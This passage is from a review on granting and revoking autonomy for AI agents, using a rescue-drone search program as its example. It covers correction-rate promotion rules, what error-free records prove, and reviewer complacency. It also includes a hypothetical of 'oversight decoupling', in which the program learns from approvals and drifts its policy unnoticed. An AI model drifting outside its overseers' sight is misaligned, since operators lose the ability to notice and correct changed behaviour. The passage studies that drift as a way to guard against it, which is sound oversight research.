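In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) give a formal rule for changing an agent's level of autonomy. They divide the agent's outputs for each skill into equal batches and measure the correction rate, which is the share of a batch that a person had to correct. To move up a level, the agent needs a correction rate below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person must authorise the change. If the team has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also pass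 it. The system lowers the level without authorisation as soon as the correction rate rises too far.

Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible, because a wrong demotion wastes some time while a wrong promotion may lose the team a drone. But the rule as written also requires improvement between batches, so an agent that needed no corrections in either batch could never be promoted. A limit on the correction rate would be enough, without comparing the batches.

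Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to find out which. Their pilot used one language model to score another's answers, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and did not test the promotion rule.

How far to raise a machine's autonomy also depends on who will answer for the results. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's permitted level by the accountability an organisation is willing to assume, and predicts that most real uses will stay at the lower three of its five levels. None of these proposals includes evidence that teams that raise autonomy step by step have fewer serious failures than teams that keep their initial level.

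### What a clean record proves

Suppose the program has made *n* recalls without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the recalls are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence.

| Recalls without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
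| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the record contains one error, the team needs about 473 recalls instead of 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the stakes. If a correct automatic recall saves the operator ten seconds and a wrong one adds an hour of work, automation saves time overall only when the error rate is below 1 in 361. Showing that takes about 1,080 recalls without an error, or 90 weeks for a crew that makes 12 a week. Where an error could kill someone, collecting the required record may take longer than the program's working life. Jarmak concludes that even a perfect local record cannot justify giving the machine more autonomy over such an action.

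The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every error. If the operator notices only 30% of them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.3% after 300 recalls with no noticed errors. The record also looks cleaner as the operator checks less, even if the error rate stays the same.

The inference is even weaker when the work changes. If only 10 of the 300 recalls took place in strong wind, and all 10 were error-free, the error rate in strong wind could still plausibly be as high as 26%. If half of the winter's recalls are in strong wind, the overall error rate could be as high as 13%, even though the record seemed to guarantee 1%.

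When a team tracks many kinds of action, some can have error-free records by luck. An agent that gets 5% of cases wrong still has a 21% chance of completing 30 in a row without an error. Across 20 such kinds of action, about four will have no errors, and the team would give the agent more autonomy on those.

A new version of the program reopens the question of how much autonomy it should have, because the record describes the old version. Jarmak applies this to changes in an agent's instructions and surrounding software as well as in the model. A crew with 12 recalls a week and an update every two months accumulates at most about 100 recalls per version, so its limit stays near 3%.

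Some evidence can carry over from one version of a program to the next. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, replays stored cases on each new version and automatically lowers the agent's autonomy level if the results get worse. A search service could run 300 past recalls through a simulator overnight. This would reveal old abilities that the update had broken, but not new kinds of failure in situations the service had not stored. It is safer to lower the program's autonomy after each update and restore it once the replay and a short period of supervised flying have gone well.

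### Agents whose plans and aims change

Updates happen on known dates, but some agents also change between them. Lou and colleagues argue that this is a problem for teaming theory. Accounts of shared mental models and shared situation awareness assume that people and machines correct their misunderstandings as they work, so that their expectations gradually converge, which requires the machine to stay roughly the same.

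Language-model agents revise their plans during a task and produce text whose basis is hard to check. The settings that govern them can also shift from one task to the next as developers change their instructions, tools or memory, which Lou and colleagues call "regime uncertainty". This can lead to "corrective obsolescence", in which an expectation the person has corrected becomes wrong again because the agent's priorities have changed.

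Feedback can also mislead the agent. Suppose the search program learns from the operator's approvals. The operator approves most closer looks quickly because the program is usually right, and the program treats each approval as evidence that the look was worthwhile. It begins to order looks at fainter warm spots, and the operator approves those too. Each step seems reasonable, but the drones gradually spend more time hovering and less time covering new ground, though nobody chose this change. The operator can follow every drone on the map without seeing that the policy has changed. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling".

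Their paper is a commentary and has no data on how often any of this happens. A rescue service can also control part of the problem by refusing automatic updates, logging changed instructions, and stopping the program from learning during operations. People change their aims too, although the paper argues that shared norms and accountability restrain a human colleague more than an agent. The claim that experience may cause partners to diverge is still worth testing, but little existing research could test it. In their review, Wang and colleagues found that long-term team improvement was among the least explored stages. Researchers could ask operators every week to predict what the program would do in a fixed set of situations, and see whether their accuracy rises, levels off or falls after each change.

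Lou and colleagues recommend staged control, in which an agent needs fresh authorisation before it extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to another system. The search program could also need authorisation before it changes how faint a warm spot can be and still justify a closer look. The request would have to include the old and new thresholds and the extra flying time the change would require, because an operator who saw only the next closer look would probably approve it like all the others.
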